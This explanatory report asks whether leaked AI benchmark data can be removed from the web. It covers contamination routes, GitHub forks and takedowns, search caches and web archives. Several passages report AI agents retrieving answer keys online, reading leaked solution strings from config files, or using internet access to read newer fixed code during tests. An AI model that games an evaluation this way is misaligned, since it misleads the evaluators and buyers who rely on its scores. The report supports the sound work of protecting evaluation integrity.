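# Can leaked evaluation data be withdrawn from an internet that AI agents browse?

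## How evaluation data leaks, and what withdrawing it would mean

People use benchmarks to compare AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. An item may be a multiple-choice question in chemistry, a bug to fix in a real software library, or a hacking puzzle with a secret string to find. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the better-known benchmarks, has 2,500 expert-written questions across more than a hundred fields. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and governments take them as evidence of what the model can do.

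Evaluation results are good evidence only if the model did not already have the answers. A leak occurs when items, answers or solutions become available, by accident or on purpose, where tested models can find them or their training data may include them. Most of this material is text on the web, which is easy to copy, and many of the models under test can now browse. Whoever runs a leaked benchmark therefore has to work out whether taking the pages down would make the scores trustworthy again.

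### Why the answers must stay unknown

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question: "A bakery numbers its loaves from 1 to 500 and throws away every loaf whose number contains the digit 7. How many loaves remain?" The answer is 405, because each run of a hundred numbers includes 19 with a 7, so 95 loaves are thrown away. The question stands in for a whole class of problems, because a model that works its way to 405 has shown that it can count under a constraint and will probably manage the same with 600 loaves or a different digit.

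This inference fails when the model already has the answer. It answers 405 and gets the point, but the evaluator learns nothing about how it would do with 600 loaves. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, observe that good test problems tend to be hard to solve and easy to check. Knowing the answer removes nearly all of the work, and they think it also compromises very similar problems for the same test-taker.

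One response is to keep the test secret. In a testing programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned to open in summer 2026, developers submit their models and NIST tests them on sequestered data that should not be in any model's training set, according to NIST's *FAQs*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, recommends the looser approach of keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Hiding only the answers probably helps less than it seems to, because once the bakery question is public, anyone can solve it and post the answer, 405.

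Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from inspecting it or reproducing its results, and it protects the test only partly. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types according to the countermeasure each one defeats. They say a private test set blocks only the most direct type.

### Two routes from a leak to a score

Suppose someone posts the bakery question and its answer on a homework-help site. A program copies the page as part of a crawl, which is a bulk copy of many web pages, and a developer builds a training corpus from the crawl. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each prediction its weights (the numbers that determine its output) are adjusted slightly to make the correct text more likely. If the corpus contains enough copies of the page, the model learns to answer the question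 about the loaves with "405". Months later, the model takes the test with no internet connection and gives the right answer without working it out.

This is training-time contamination, in which a model's training data included test items or close variants of them. A variant of the question about numbered buns could do the same damage as the original, and a filter that searches for the exact wording would miss it. Contamination does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model may learn nothing usable from a page that appears once in an enormous corpus.

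The other way evaluation data leaks doesn't require the model to train on it. A model whose training ended before anyone wrote the bakery question can still find the answer if it runs as an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal on its own over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The agent can type the gist of the question into a search engine, open the homework-help page, read the answer, 405, and submit it. Evaluators have caught agents retrieving test items or answers from the web during a test, which is called search-time contamination.

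*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) usefully narrows the definition by requiring that the retrieved clue derive from the evaluation set itself. This separates finding the answer key, which lets an agent skip the work, from the research browsing agents are meant to do, such as looking up a general method for counting numbers without a given digit. The distinction is less clear for items that ask for a plain fact, because legitimate sources contain the answer too.

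In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of exposure. At the mildest level, the search results only point to the benchmark, for instance through a dataset's name in a web address. At the next, a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage its writer based it on, but not the answer. At the most serious level, a page contains both the question and the answer.

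Leaked evaluation data can contaminate a model's training only if it appears before the training data are complete, but an agent can find a page posted the morning of the test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, makes this point about what it calls solution contamination, a broader category that also includes answers available in the test environment. An agent may therefore find leaked answers to a benchmark that is too new to have contaminated its model's training.

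Contaminated weights affect every later run of the same test with that model, whereas a search hit affects only one run, which the evaluator can repeat with the web switched off. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators should record contamination from search alongside the reported score, because a label on the benchmark cannot capture it.

### Where leaks come from

Many benchmarks leak on the day they appear, because their owners publish questions and answers together so that others can check and reuse them. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated.

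In some cases the answers were online before the benchmark existed. The fix for a SWE-bench bug is in later versions of the same software. Cybench takes its hacking puzzles from past competitions, and competitors and organisers often post walkthroughs afterwards. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) advised benchmark builders to avoid data that appears online with its solution, to encrypt any test data they publish, and to forbid derivative copies in the licence. The advice comes too late for a benchmark already built on public material, because its owner can't expect a software project to remove its bug fixes.

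Other owners compromise by gating their datasets, which users can then download only after logging in and accepting conditions. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are both gated on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. But the gate controls only the first download. Anyone who has passed through it can upload an ungated mirror, a full copy on another account, site or network, perhaps only for convenience. Han and colleagues trace the contamination they observed to third-party uploads of this kind.

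Re-uploads can also remove the canary string, a unique string that benchmark owners often place in their test files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of training data, and auditors can use it to detect when a developer did not. It works only while every copy carries it. Han and colleagues saw third parties remove the canary from copies of both benchmarks.

People also leak test items a few at a time by quoting them. Papers print sample questions, bloggers discuss them, and exam-preparation sites and forums reproduce those taken from human exams. Even a description of the test data can reveal useful information. Sculley and colleagues, who write from experience at the competition platform Kaggle, recall an earthquake-prediction contest whose test data a research paper had described, with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage.

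Agent logs, which record what an agent received, retrieved and answered, are useful for auditing but can leak benchmark data. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to open up their search records so that auditors can spot contamination. Han and colleagues warn that shared logs spread benchmark data beyond where it was first published, but they still released their own complete logs so that others could audit them. Redacting the benchmark items first would limit the spread, but it would also make the logs harder to audit.

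Some evaluation data leaks by mistake. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench solution string from a configuration file where someone had included it by accident. Sculley and colleagues list old versions of private test sets that had not been kept private. Sending test items to a company's model over the internet is a borderline case, because secrecy then depends on the company's promise not to store the text or train on it.

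Finally, people release items on purpose. An owner who regularly replaces a benchmark's questions may publish the old ones so that outsiders can check past results. Someone could also post answers to questions still in use, to inflate scores or ruin the test.

The origin of a leak largely settles who is able to remove it.

| Origin | Where the copies usually sit | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
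| Published with the benchmark | The owner's repository or dataset page, and sometimes the older web pages behind the items | The owner, except for pages that belong to others |
| Re-uploaded by a user | Other accounts on the same host, or other sites | The uploader or the host |
| Quoted in papers, blogs or agent logs | Journals, personal sites, forums, log collections | The author or publisher, who may have to edit a page that is otherwise legitimate |
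| Exposed by mistake | A file in the test environment, or an old version of the dataset | The owner or evaluator, if nobody has copied it yet |
| Released on purpose | Wherever the person releasing it chose | That person, who may refuse, or the host |

Sculley and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, treating an evaluation as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model. Under that rule, deletion can never restore a benchmark. Their paper argues for competitions with fresh tasks, which are Kaggle's business, but the rule is sound as a caution to people designing new tests. It is less useful to people who already depend on a public benchmark, because exposure makes contamination possible but does not show whether a particular model learned a particular item.

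### Three senses of "withdrawn"

Suppose the owner of the bakery item gets the homework-help site to delete the page. The item is now withdrawn at the source, meaning the original host no longer serves it. Anyone can verify this by visiting the page's address.

Search engines and other services keep a cache, a stored copy of a page that lets them answer queries faster, so an agent might still read the answer, "405", after the original page is gone. It might also find the answer on a mirror of the page. The item is out of agents' reach only when they can't retrieve any copy with the tools they have during the test.

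Whether that condition holds depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent whose search covers a few medical databases can reach much less than one with a command line that can download from any address. CAISI once gave agents internet access so that they could install the software a task required, and found one using that access to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. The condition is also hard to verify, because a search that finds nothing may have missed a copy. But an evaluator can meet it without deleting anything, by disconnecting the test machine from the internet.

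Disconnecting the machine doesn't help if the model trained on the page before it disappeared. The model can still produce 405 from its weights, and asking a website to remove the page won't change them. The weights can also hold more than the answer. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), when a model reproduces a test example, that is usually hard to explain unless the model had seen the example before.

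In the most demanding sense, therefore, a leak is withdrawn only when models score as they would have if it had never happened. Nobody can observe what those scores would have been, so evaluators have to estimate them, and the estimate will differ from model to model. The bakery item may still be a valid test for a model whose training data predate the leak, but not for its successor. A leak may even have no effect while the page is still online, if the model would have counted the loaves correctly anyway.

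This last sense matters most for judging what a model can do. Deletion still helps, mainly by limiting how many future crawls and agents come across the item.

### The order of work

Someone who finds that a benchmark has leaked has reason to start by getting the copies taken down, since another crawl could collect a page each week it stays up. The remaining steps are roughly as follows.

1. Ask code and dataset hosts to take down the original and its mirrors.
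2. Pursue the copies that remain in search caches, web archives and crawls.
3. Measure what browsing agents can still find.
4. Put the surviving copies on a blocklist, a list of addresses or text patterns that an agent's search tools must not return during a test, and score the models again.
5. Find out which models trained on the leaked items.
6. Try to undo the contamination. Decontamination removes test items from training data before training, or corrects scores afterwards; unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on them.
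7. If the leak was deliberate, consider whether the person behind it can and will release the material again.
8. Decide whether to keep the benchmark, trim the spoiled items, or retire it, which means announcing the end of its use as evidence of what current models can do.

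## Taking copies down from code and dataset hosts

A leak in the owner's own files should be the easiest to reverse. Suppose the team behind the bakery question keeps its benchmark in a public repository on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and a team member mistakenly uploads the answer file, which contains "405". GitHub runs on Git, a program that saves every change as a commit and keeps the earlier commits, so after the file is deleted, any visitor can still open the version from before the deletion. The owner has to remove the file from the project's history too, and then deal with the copies that belong to other people.

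### The owner's own repository

Making the repository private is the quickest step and immediately shuts out new visitors, but it doesn't remove forks, which are linked copies that other users make on their own accounts. According to GitHub's *Forks*, when a public repository goes private, its public forks stay public in a separate network, and when the owner deletes it, one of the active forks replaces it as the head of the network. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* explains that this is meant to let people who have built on a fork continue without needing new permissions. Making the repository private detaches the forks from the original, so a careful owner saves a list of them first.

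The owner next has to remove the file from the repository's history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* is written for passwords and personal data, but its steps work for any file. The owner downloads a full copy of the repository, runs a tool that rebuilds the history without the file, checks the result, and overwrites the version on GitHub. If the file was ever renamed or moved, the owner also has to list its earlier paths, or the old versions stay in the history.

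Rewriting a Git repository's history to remove a file changes the hash of the first commit that contained the file and of every commit after it, because Git computes each commit's hash from its contents and ancestry. Scripts that request a version by its old hash then break, which is a problem for benchmarks because evaluators often fix the exact version of the test code to keep their results comparable. The rewrite can also draw attention to what the owner wanted to hide, since anyone with an older copy can compare the two histories and see what was removed. And if one colleague updates an old copy in the usual way and uploads it again, the answer file will be back in the repository.

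Even after a clean rewrite of the repository's history, the file may remain in other people's copies, in GitHub's cached views of old commits, and in pull requests, which are proposals to change a repository. GitHub locks the commits it stores for a pull request, so the owner cannot overwrite them and has to ask for help. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, tells its developers to ask GitHub Support to remove cached views and pull-request references. GitHub staff can then delete the references, purge the file from storage and clear the cache.

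GitHub's clean-up process does not delete the data while any branch, tag, pull request or fork still references the commit. The owner of a much-forked benchmark therefore depends on every fork holder to clean up or delete their fork, and some of them will have abandoned their accounts years ago.

GitHub's first advice about a leaked password is to change it, which may be enough on its own because the leaked copies then stop working. A test answer can't be changed this way, since the answer to the bakery question will always be 405. The closest equivalent is to replace the question, but that doesn't restore the comparison with last year's scores.

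### Why deleted commits persist

Many owners will skip the purge and delete the repository, but that often fails. Writing for the company Truffle Security, Joe Leon explains in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network with shared data. Deleting one repository removes the visible pointers to its commits, but the commits stay in the shared store, and anyone who has a commit's hash can still open it through another repository in the network.

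A deleted file can therefore stay readable through a fork that never received it. Suppose a user forks the bakery benchmark in March and never updates the fork. The owner uploads the answer file in April and deletes the whole repository in May. The April commit can still be viewed through the fork, even though the fork never received the answer file. Leon found a real case in which a large technology company had published an employee's private key. The company deleted the repository as soon as it heard about the leak, but the key was still readable through a fork.

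When a private GitHub repository becomes public, the commits pushed to its private forks up to that point become public too. A benchmark team might well keep its questions in a private repository and its held-out answers in a private fork of it. Publishing the questions would then publish the answers too. The team can avoid this by starting the public version as a new repository with no shared history.

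Leon found 40 working access keys in deleted forks of three much-forked repositories belonging to a large AI company. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched on a far larger scale for commits that developers had dropped by rewriting history. Going back to 2020, he found thousands of secrets that still worked. One dropped commit that he opened as an example was still on GitHub ten years later.

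Leon and Brizinov both conclude that such data stays up indefinitely, which is probably too strong. GitHub describes a way to purge unreferenced commits, and neither writer tested whether a commit survives after its owner requests a purge. Their findings show what happens when developers delete or overwrite something and do nothing more, which is no doubt what most developers do.

For a benchmark, a leftover commit is also less dangerous than a public page. It does not appear in the ordinary view of the repository, and an agent that searches the web for the bakery question is unlikely to find it. An agent is more likely to reach it through an old link. Researchers often cite an exact version of a dataset so that others can reproduce their work, and such a link in a paper or forum post can lead an agent straight to the answer file until GitHub purges it.

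### Copies on other people's accounts

Owners who can't delete a copy themselves can ask the user who posted it to take it down. GitHub recommends a polite message as a first step, and this may well be enough for a mirror made only for convenience. If it isn't, the main formal tool is a copyright complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The law protects hosting companies from liability for what their users upload, as long as they act on valid complaints from copyright holders.

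Under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub promptly disables a repository if a complaint covers all of it. If the complaint covers only some files, GitHub can't block them individually, so it gives the user about one business day to remove them and disables the repository if the user does nothing. If the user makes changes, the copyright owner has to check them, and GitHub considers the complaint withdrawn if it hears nothing from the owner for more than two weeks. A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can file a counter notice. GitHub then restores the material unless the copyright owner reports a lawsuit within 10 to 14 days.

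This procedure works better for a film studio than for a benchmark owner. Complainants act under penalty of perjury and must first establish that they own the work and that the copy is unauthorised. Many benchmarks carry open licences that permit copying, so their owners have no grounds to complain about a faithful mirror. An owner whose licence forbids derivative copies, as *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* advised, has a stronger case, but may not hold the rights to items taken from other people's software or exams. Copyright also protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it, so a blogger who explains in fresh words that 405 loaves remain probably infringes nothing.

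GitHub has a second removal process, for private information, which an owner without a copyright claim might try. It covers passwords, network diagrams and other confidential material whose exposure creates a specific security risk. It excludes files that pose no such risk, even if someone finds them objectionable, so an answer key to a chemistry test would be unlikely to qualify. The owner of an openly licensed benchmark would therefore have to persuade people to remove their copies.

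GitHub does not disable a repository's forks along with the original, because they belong to other users who may have changed them or have their own right to the material. The complainant has to examine the forks and list the infringing ones. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* introduced this requirement, along with the practice of separating unlisted forks from the network so that they stay online. However, if the network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the complainant swears that, based on a representative number of forks, most or all infringe as much as the original does.

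GitHub publishes the takedown complaints it receives, with personal details removed, and puts a link to the complaint where the material used to be. Owners should identify the leaked files by URL and avoid quoting any test items, because the published complaint could otherwise become another copy.

Re-uploads are harder to trace than forks. If a user downloads the bakery benchmark and puts it on Hugging Face under another name, nothing links the new page to the old one, and the owner can find it only by searching. Third parties have re-uploaded Humanity's Last Exam in this way, even though access to the original is gated. The owner must then send each site a separate request, because the GitHub rule that lets one statement cover a hundred forks doesn't apply to copies on other sites.

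### The Claude Code takedown

The best-documented recent takedown involved software, not evaluation data. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. A file in the release pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and some 500,000 lines of code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that users had mirrored the code across GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

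Anthropic withdrew the release and issued copyright takedowns. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes GitHub as acting against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", which some headlines counted as 8,100 takedown requests. GitHub had applied its rule for large networks. It had used the same rule for Anthropic in March 2025, against a network of 438 repositories, according to a notice published by GitHub (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code's source had leaked once before, in February 2025, and that Anthropic had taken the public code down.

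The 2026 takedowns affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic keeps an official public repository of examples and documentation for Claude Code, which anyone may fork. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that some developers who had forked only that repository received takedown notices. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said that this was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, writes that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to reinstate the others.

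The 97 repositories that Anthropic still objected to after the correction were about 1.2 percent of the 8,100 that GitHub had disabled. Some of the others may have held leaked code that Anthropic missed in its shorter list. Even so, the episode shows that the large-network rule can disable far more repositories than necessary, and a university group that did the same to its own users would probably lose much of their goodwill.

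Takedowns partly worked on exact copies. PiunikaWeb found the leaked files harder to find a day after the leak, though that doesn't mean they had all been removed. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, mentions copies on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. A personal blog is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because such platforms often have no central operator who could act on a complaint.

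The takedown did not remove rewritten versions of the program. Overnight, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, to rewrite the program's core in another programming language, and published the result as Claw-Code. About 100,000 users bookmarked it on GitHub, and it was still online when Jenkins wrote a month later. In her view, whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright is legally untested.

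Anyone with a language model could reword a leaked benchmark in the same way, with much less work, by changing 500 loaves to 500 buns and making similar changes to every other item. The new questions would still give an agent most of what it needs, but the owner would have a weaker legal claim and no exact wording to search for.

Large-scale removals of this kind are now fairly common on GitHub. In 2025 the company processed 2,661 takedown notices that affected 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The average was about 18 repositories per notice, but August and November alone account for nearly half the repositories, which TorrentFreak takes as a sign of a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks.

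### What became of withdrawn datasets and papers

News reports follow a takedown for a few days or weeks. The best long-term evidence comes from research datasets that their owners withdrew for reasons unrelated to testing. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs it had published for training face recognition, after a dispute over the rights of the people pictured. DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of pedestrians at Duke University, is another well-known case.

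Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, looked for software projects that still used any of seven withdrawn datasets. They found none with GitHub's own search, so they searched Google for each dataset's name together with the word "GitHub". Their results from 2022 follow.

| Withdrawn dataset | Repositories found | Machine learning projects using the dataset |
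|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 13 | 4 |
| DukeMTMC | 12 | 2 |
| MegaFace | 15 | 8 |
| VGGFace | 7 | 5 |
| Brainwash | 5 | 4 |
| Tiny Images | 2 | 2 |
| UCCS | 0 | 0 |

A 2021 study by Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, found 21 GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. Chen and colleagues, who cite the study, could find only four by December 2022, a drop of about 80 percent.

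These figures are encouraging for removal, though they may overstate its effect. The two teams may have searched in different ways, and Chen and colleagues found dozens of repositories with one search engine and none with another. Projects can fade for reasons unrelated to a withdrawal, such as their developers moving on to newer data. The figures also count projects that use a dataset, not copies that a stranger can download, and a project can run for years on a file that its developers saved before the withdrawal. Chen and colleagues conclude that use is falling and that withdrawn datasets can still be found through leftover files.

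The zero for UCCS, a set of photographs for testing face recognition, is the most encouraging result in the table. It at least shows that a withdrawn dataset can become hard to find on a major code host. But for the owner of a leaked test, four remaining projects may be no better than 21 if one of the four links to a complete copy.

A dataset can stay in use after its original address stops working. In a preliminary survey of 40 well-known image datasets, Chen and colleagues found three that no longer opened at their original address, and assumed that their owners had withdrawn them. Software projects were still using two of the three, MegaFace and Tiny Images, which also appear in the table. Datasets can also disappear through neglect. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 151 collections of software bugs, lists keeping a dataset usable over the long term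 among the difficulties its maintainers face. Neglect is unlikely to help owners of leaked tests much, because the data lost this way is mostly data that few people want, and people have a reason to keep copies of a benchmark in current use.

The clearest case of disappearance comes from arXiv, where mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) was building a program to judge whether a theorem is new, and wanted to test it on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because someone else had already proved the result. The program needs a paper's source files, which are used to typeset the text. Porto collected 26 suitable papers, but when he tried to add more, he found that the source files of withdrawn papers were no longer available. None of the 25 papers in a random sample of those withdrawn for duplication still had source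 files to download, and the original 26 had lost theirs too.

Finding none out of 25 does not prove that the rate is zero. If 11 percent of withdrawn papers still had their source files, a random sample of 25 would miss them all about one time in twenty. But Porto found no exceptions elsewhere either, and a consistent practice at the host would explain the result better than luck would. The conditions were also about as favourable as possible, because one site held the official copy and could remove it by itself.

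However, Porto's first 26 papers had already been withdrawn when he downloaded their source files, so the files must have been removed some time later, and anyone could have copied them in between. Porto did, and he notes that the material now survives only in local copies. His finding also covers only source files, and a test question printed in a paper is just as legible in the PDF.

### The odds of removing every copy

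These cases suggest that a determined owner can often get a particular copy removed, but getting every copy removed is much harder. If there are *n* copies and the owner has probability *p* of removing each one, independently of the others, the probability of removing them all is *p*ⁿ. With 20 copies and a 90 percent chance for each, that is about 12 percent. Raising the chance for each copy to 99 percent gives about 82 percent.

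| Number of copies | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 97 | 0.00004 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The last row uses the number of repositories in Anthropic's corrected request. To be 95 percent sure of removing even 20 copies, an owner would need *p* to be about 0.997, or roughly one failure in 390 attempts.

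Few owners will get near that, because *p* covers both finding a copy and getting it removed. An owner who finds 95 percent of copies and gets 95 percent of those removed has a *p* of about 0.90, which is in the first column of the table. For a copy on a platform that ignores complaints, *p* is close to zero, and one such copy makes the whole product close to zero.

Removals are often not independent of each other, which sometimes helps the owner of the data. Suppose 18 of the 20 copies are in one fork network, and the host either disables the whole network or leaves it alone. The owner then needs three successes instead of 20: the network and the two copies elsewhere. At 90 percent each, the chance of removing everything rises from 0.12 to 0.9³, or 0.73, because fewer separate decisions have to go the owner's way. GitHub's rule for large networks is useful for this reason, despite the harm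 it did in the Claude Code case. A network of 60 forks falls below the rule's threshold, so the data owner has to list every fork.

Complaints about different copies can also all fail for the same reason, such as a benchmark licence that turns out to permit copying. Suppose the owner has a 90 percent chance of holding a valid claim and every host honours valid claims. Each copy still has a 90 percent chance of being removed, as before, but now there is a 90 percent chance that all 20 copies go and a 10 percent chance that none do. This owner would do better to check the licence than to send more letters.

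The calculation also uses a fixed number of copies, but that number can grow. News of a takedown can prompt people to save and share copies they would otherwise have ignored, and someone who wants the test to stay public can upload it again.

Removing only some of the copies still helps. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of finding any given copy during a test. With 20 copies online, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the owner removes 18 of them, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Real copies differ a great deal in how easy they are to find, however. A single mirror near the top of the search results could matter more than the other 19 together, so an owner with limited time should remove that one first.

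## Removing copies from search caches, web archives and crawls

Even if the homework-help site deletes the page with the bakery answer and every mirror disappears, programs that visited the page earlier may have left copies in search caches, crawls, and web archives, which keep old pages as a historical record. An operator who agrees to remove a page often hides the copy instead of deleting it. That may stop an agent looking for that one page, but it does little to stop a developer who downloads the whole store from getting the copy.

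### Search caches

A search engine stores the text of pages its crawler has read, searches an index built from that text, and revisits the pages from time to time to pick up changes. Google and Bing used to let anyone open the stored copy through a link next to the search result. Google closed its public cache in September 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search completely kills the cache feature*. Bing removed its links that December, according to Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results*. Bing kept storing pages, and it told site owners they could still look up what its crawler had collected from their sites.

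The security company Lasso discovered by accident that an AI assistant could read such copies. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) says that one of the company's private GitHub repositories had briefly been public by mistake. GitHub now returned an error to outsiders who tried to open it, but Microsoft's Copilot could still give them its contents. ChatGPT, which also used Bing for search, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but produced no data from it. Lasso inferred that Copilot had access to Bing's stored pages.

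To find out how common this was, Lasso used a public log of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any point in 2024, then tried to open each one. When GitHub returned an error because someone had deleted the repository or made it private, Lasso searched Bing for it and extracted any cached pages. The recovered material came from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations and included more than 300 private keys and other secrets.

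TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reported that Copilot could still reach more than 20,000 repositories, but Lasso's method shows only that Bing had cached something from each, possibly just a single page in some cases. Lasso also doesn't say how many vanished repositories it looked for, so its figures don't show what share were still cached. A benchmark owner would want to know that share, and whether Bing tends to cache the answer file or only the front page.

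Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024, according to a Lasso press release (2025). Microsoft rated it as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but soon closed the web address that had served the cached pages. Copilot could still read them. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that GitHub had taken down. The repository had held a tool for bypassing the safety guardrails on Microsoft's AI products, and Microsoft was taking legal action against the group behind the tool. Copilot returned the contents of a code file that GitHub no longer served.

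Lasso sells protection against such leaks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming. The January test is still good evidence because it involved a named repository that was demonstrably gone. But the test is nearly two years old, and Microsoft may have changed what Copilot can read since then.

### Asking a search engine to forget a page

Search engines eventually drop a deleted page without any request, once their crawlers return and find it missing. To have it removed sooner, website owners can use Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, and everyone else can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool*. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* directs people to Bing's Content Removal Tool if a site has already taken the information down.

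| Tool | Who can use it | State of the page | Processing time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Removals | Verified owner of the site | May still be online | Usually up to a day | Hides the page from results for about six months |
| Google Refresh Outdated Content | Anyone with a Google account | Gone or significantly changed | A few days | Drops a missing page, or clears the old extract of a changed one |
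| Bing Content Removal | Site owners and others | Gone or changed | Up to four weeks | Removes a dead link or an outdated cached copy |

The figure for Bing comes from an adviser's answer to Kuhlmann (2025), *Remove outdated URL/image from Bing Cache*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. The adviser also quoted Bing's guidance that its crawler may take a week or a month to revisit a page.

A team that keeps its benchmark on GitHub doesn't own GitHub's website, so it will normally need the Refresh tool even for its own deleted files. It can also use the tool to ask Google to remove the dead search result for a stranger's mirror, once the uploader has deleted the mirror. This is worth doing because the extract under a search result may itself contain the answer, "405".

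Each request covers one exact address, and Google gives the example of a forum post that visitors can reach at four different addresses. A code repository needs even more requests, because every file and every earlier version of it has its own page. Only the Removals tool can hide all addresses that begin the same way.

To make a removal permanent, the site owner has to delete the page so that the server reports it as missing, put it behind a password, or add a "noindex" tag that tells search engines to leave it out. Google advises against relying on robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages, because a crawler that doesn't visit a page can't detect that it has changed.

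The server's error code also matters at Bing. In *Bing Webmaster Content Removal Tool not working*, synchropsy (2025) complained that the tool did not treat some deleted pages as broken links because their addresses still worked. The tool then required a word that was in the cached version but no longer on the page, and it rejected every word the user entered. This is one person's unresolved complaint, but a site can avoid the problem by returning a "not found" error for deleted pages.

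Removal requests to search engines change what people see in search results. Google says its Removals tool affects only Google Search, so an agent that uses another engine may still find the page. Lasso did not report testing whether a removal request to Bing would have stopped Copilot from reading a cached copy, so it is unclear how well such requests protect a benchmark from AI assistants.

### Exclusion from the Wayback Machine

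The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, runs the Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Its crawlers collect many of these copies, and anyone can ask it to save a page. Anyone who knows the address of a deleted page, including an AI agent with a web browser, can enter it and pick a date from before the deletion. An old link in a research paper may therefore lead an agent to the bakery answers even after GitHub has purged them. Google made these copies easier to find in September 2024, when it added Wayback Machine links to its search results about two weeks before shutting down its own cache.

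People can ask the Internet Archive to exclude pages from the Wayback Machine. According to its page *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, they should send the addresses, the period they want excluded, and the period during which they controlled the site or account. Staff review each request but do not guarantee an outcome, and the Internet Archive does not say how long a review takes.

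Only someone who controlled the original page can make such a request. Under the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form, a person controlled a page if they held the site's domain name, its web hosting account, or the user account that posted the material. A benchmark team can therefore request the exclusion of pages from its own GitHub account, but not pages from the homework-help site. A request will usually fail if it argues only that a page mentions the team's benchmark or links to it. Each request may cover only one domain or user account, so excluding archived mirrors from 20 accounts would take 20 requests, each from a different account holder. The Internet Archive handles copyright claims separately, but a team that has published under an open licence would probably have no more success with a claim there than at GitHub.

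The Internet Archive describes the result as exclusion and does not say that it deletes the stored files. An outsider can't easily tell whether a page has been hidden or deleted, because neither kind can be opened. If the file still exists, a change of policy or a technical mistake could make it public again. While the exclusion holds, though, agents can't open the page, which is what a benchmark owner most needs from an archive.

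Other archives need separate requests. IntelTechniques' *Archive Site Removal Guide* lists Archive.Today as another service that tries to preserve whole websites. According to the guide, robots.txt and "noarchive" tags no longer keep pages out. Other accounts still list robots.txt as one reason a page may be missing from the Wayback Machine. Because its effect is uncertain, a password is a safer way to keep pages out of archives.

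Some publishers now try to stop the Internet Archive from copying their sites at all. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. were limiting the Archive's access because they feared AI companies would collect their articles from it. By May more than 340 local news sites in the United States were also limiting access, many of them owned by five large chains, according to the Nieman Lab analysis quoted in Techdirt's *Internet archive stories*.

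Blocking the Internet Archive's crawler reduces future copies but leaves existing captures in place unless the site also asks for their exclusion. The owner of a leaked benchmark can't make this choice for the sites that host the copies, and a forum or code host has little reason to give up its whole archived history because of one test. Losing archived pages also harms the public. More than 200 journalists have signed a petition supporting the archive, and one of them, who covers an area of New York with few surviving newspapers, relies on it for articles from defunct ones.

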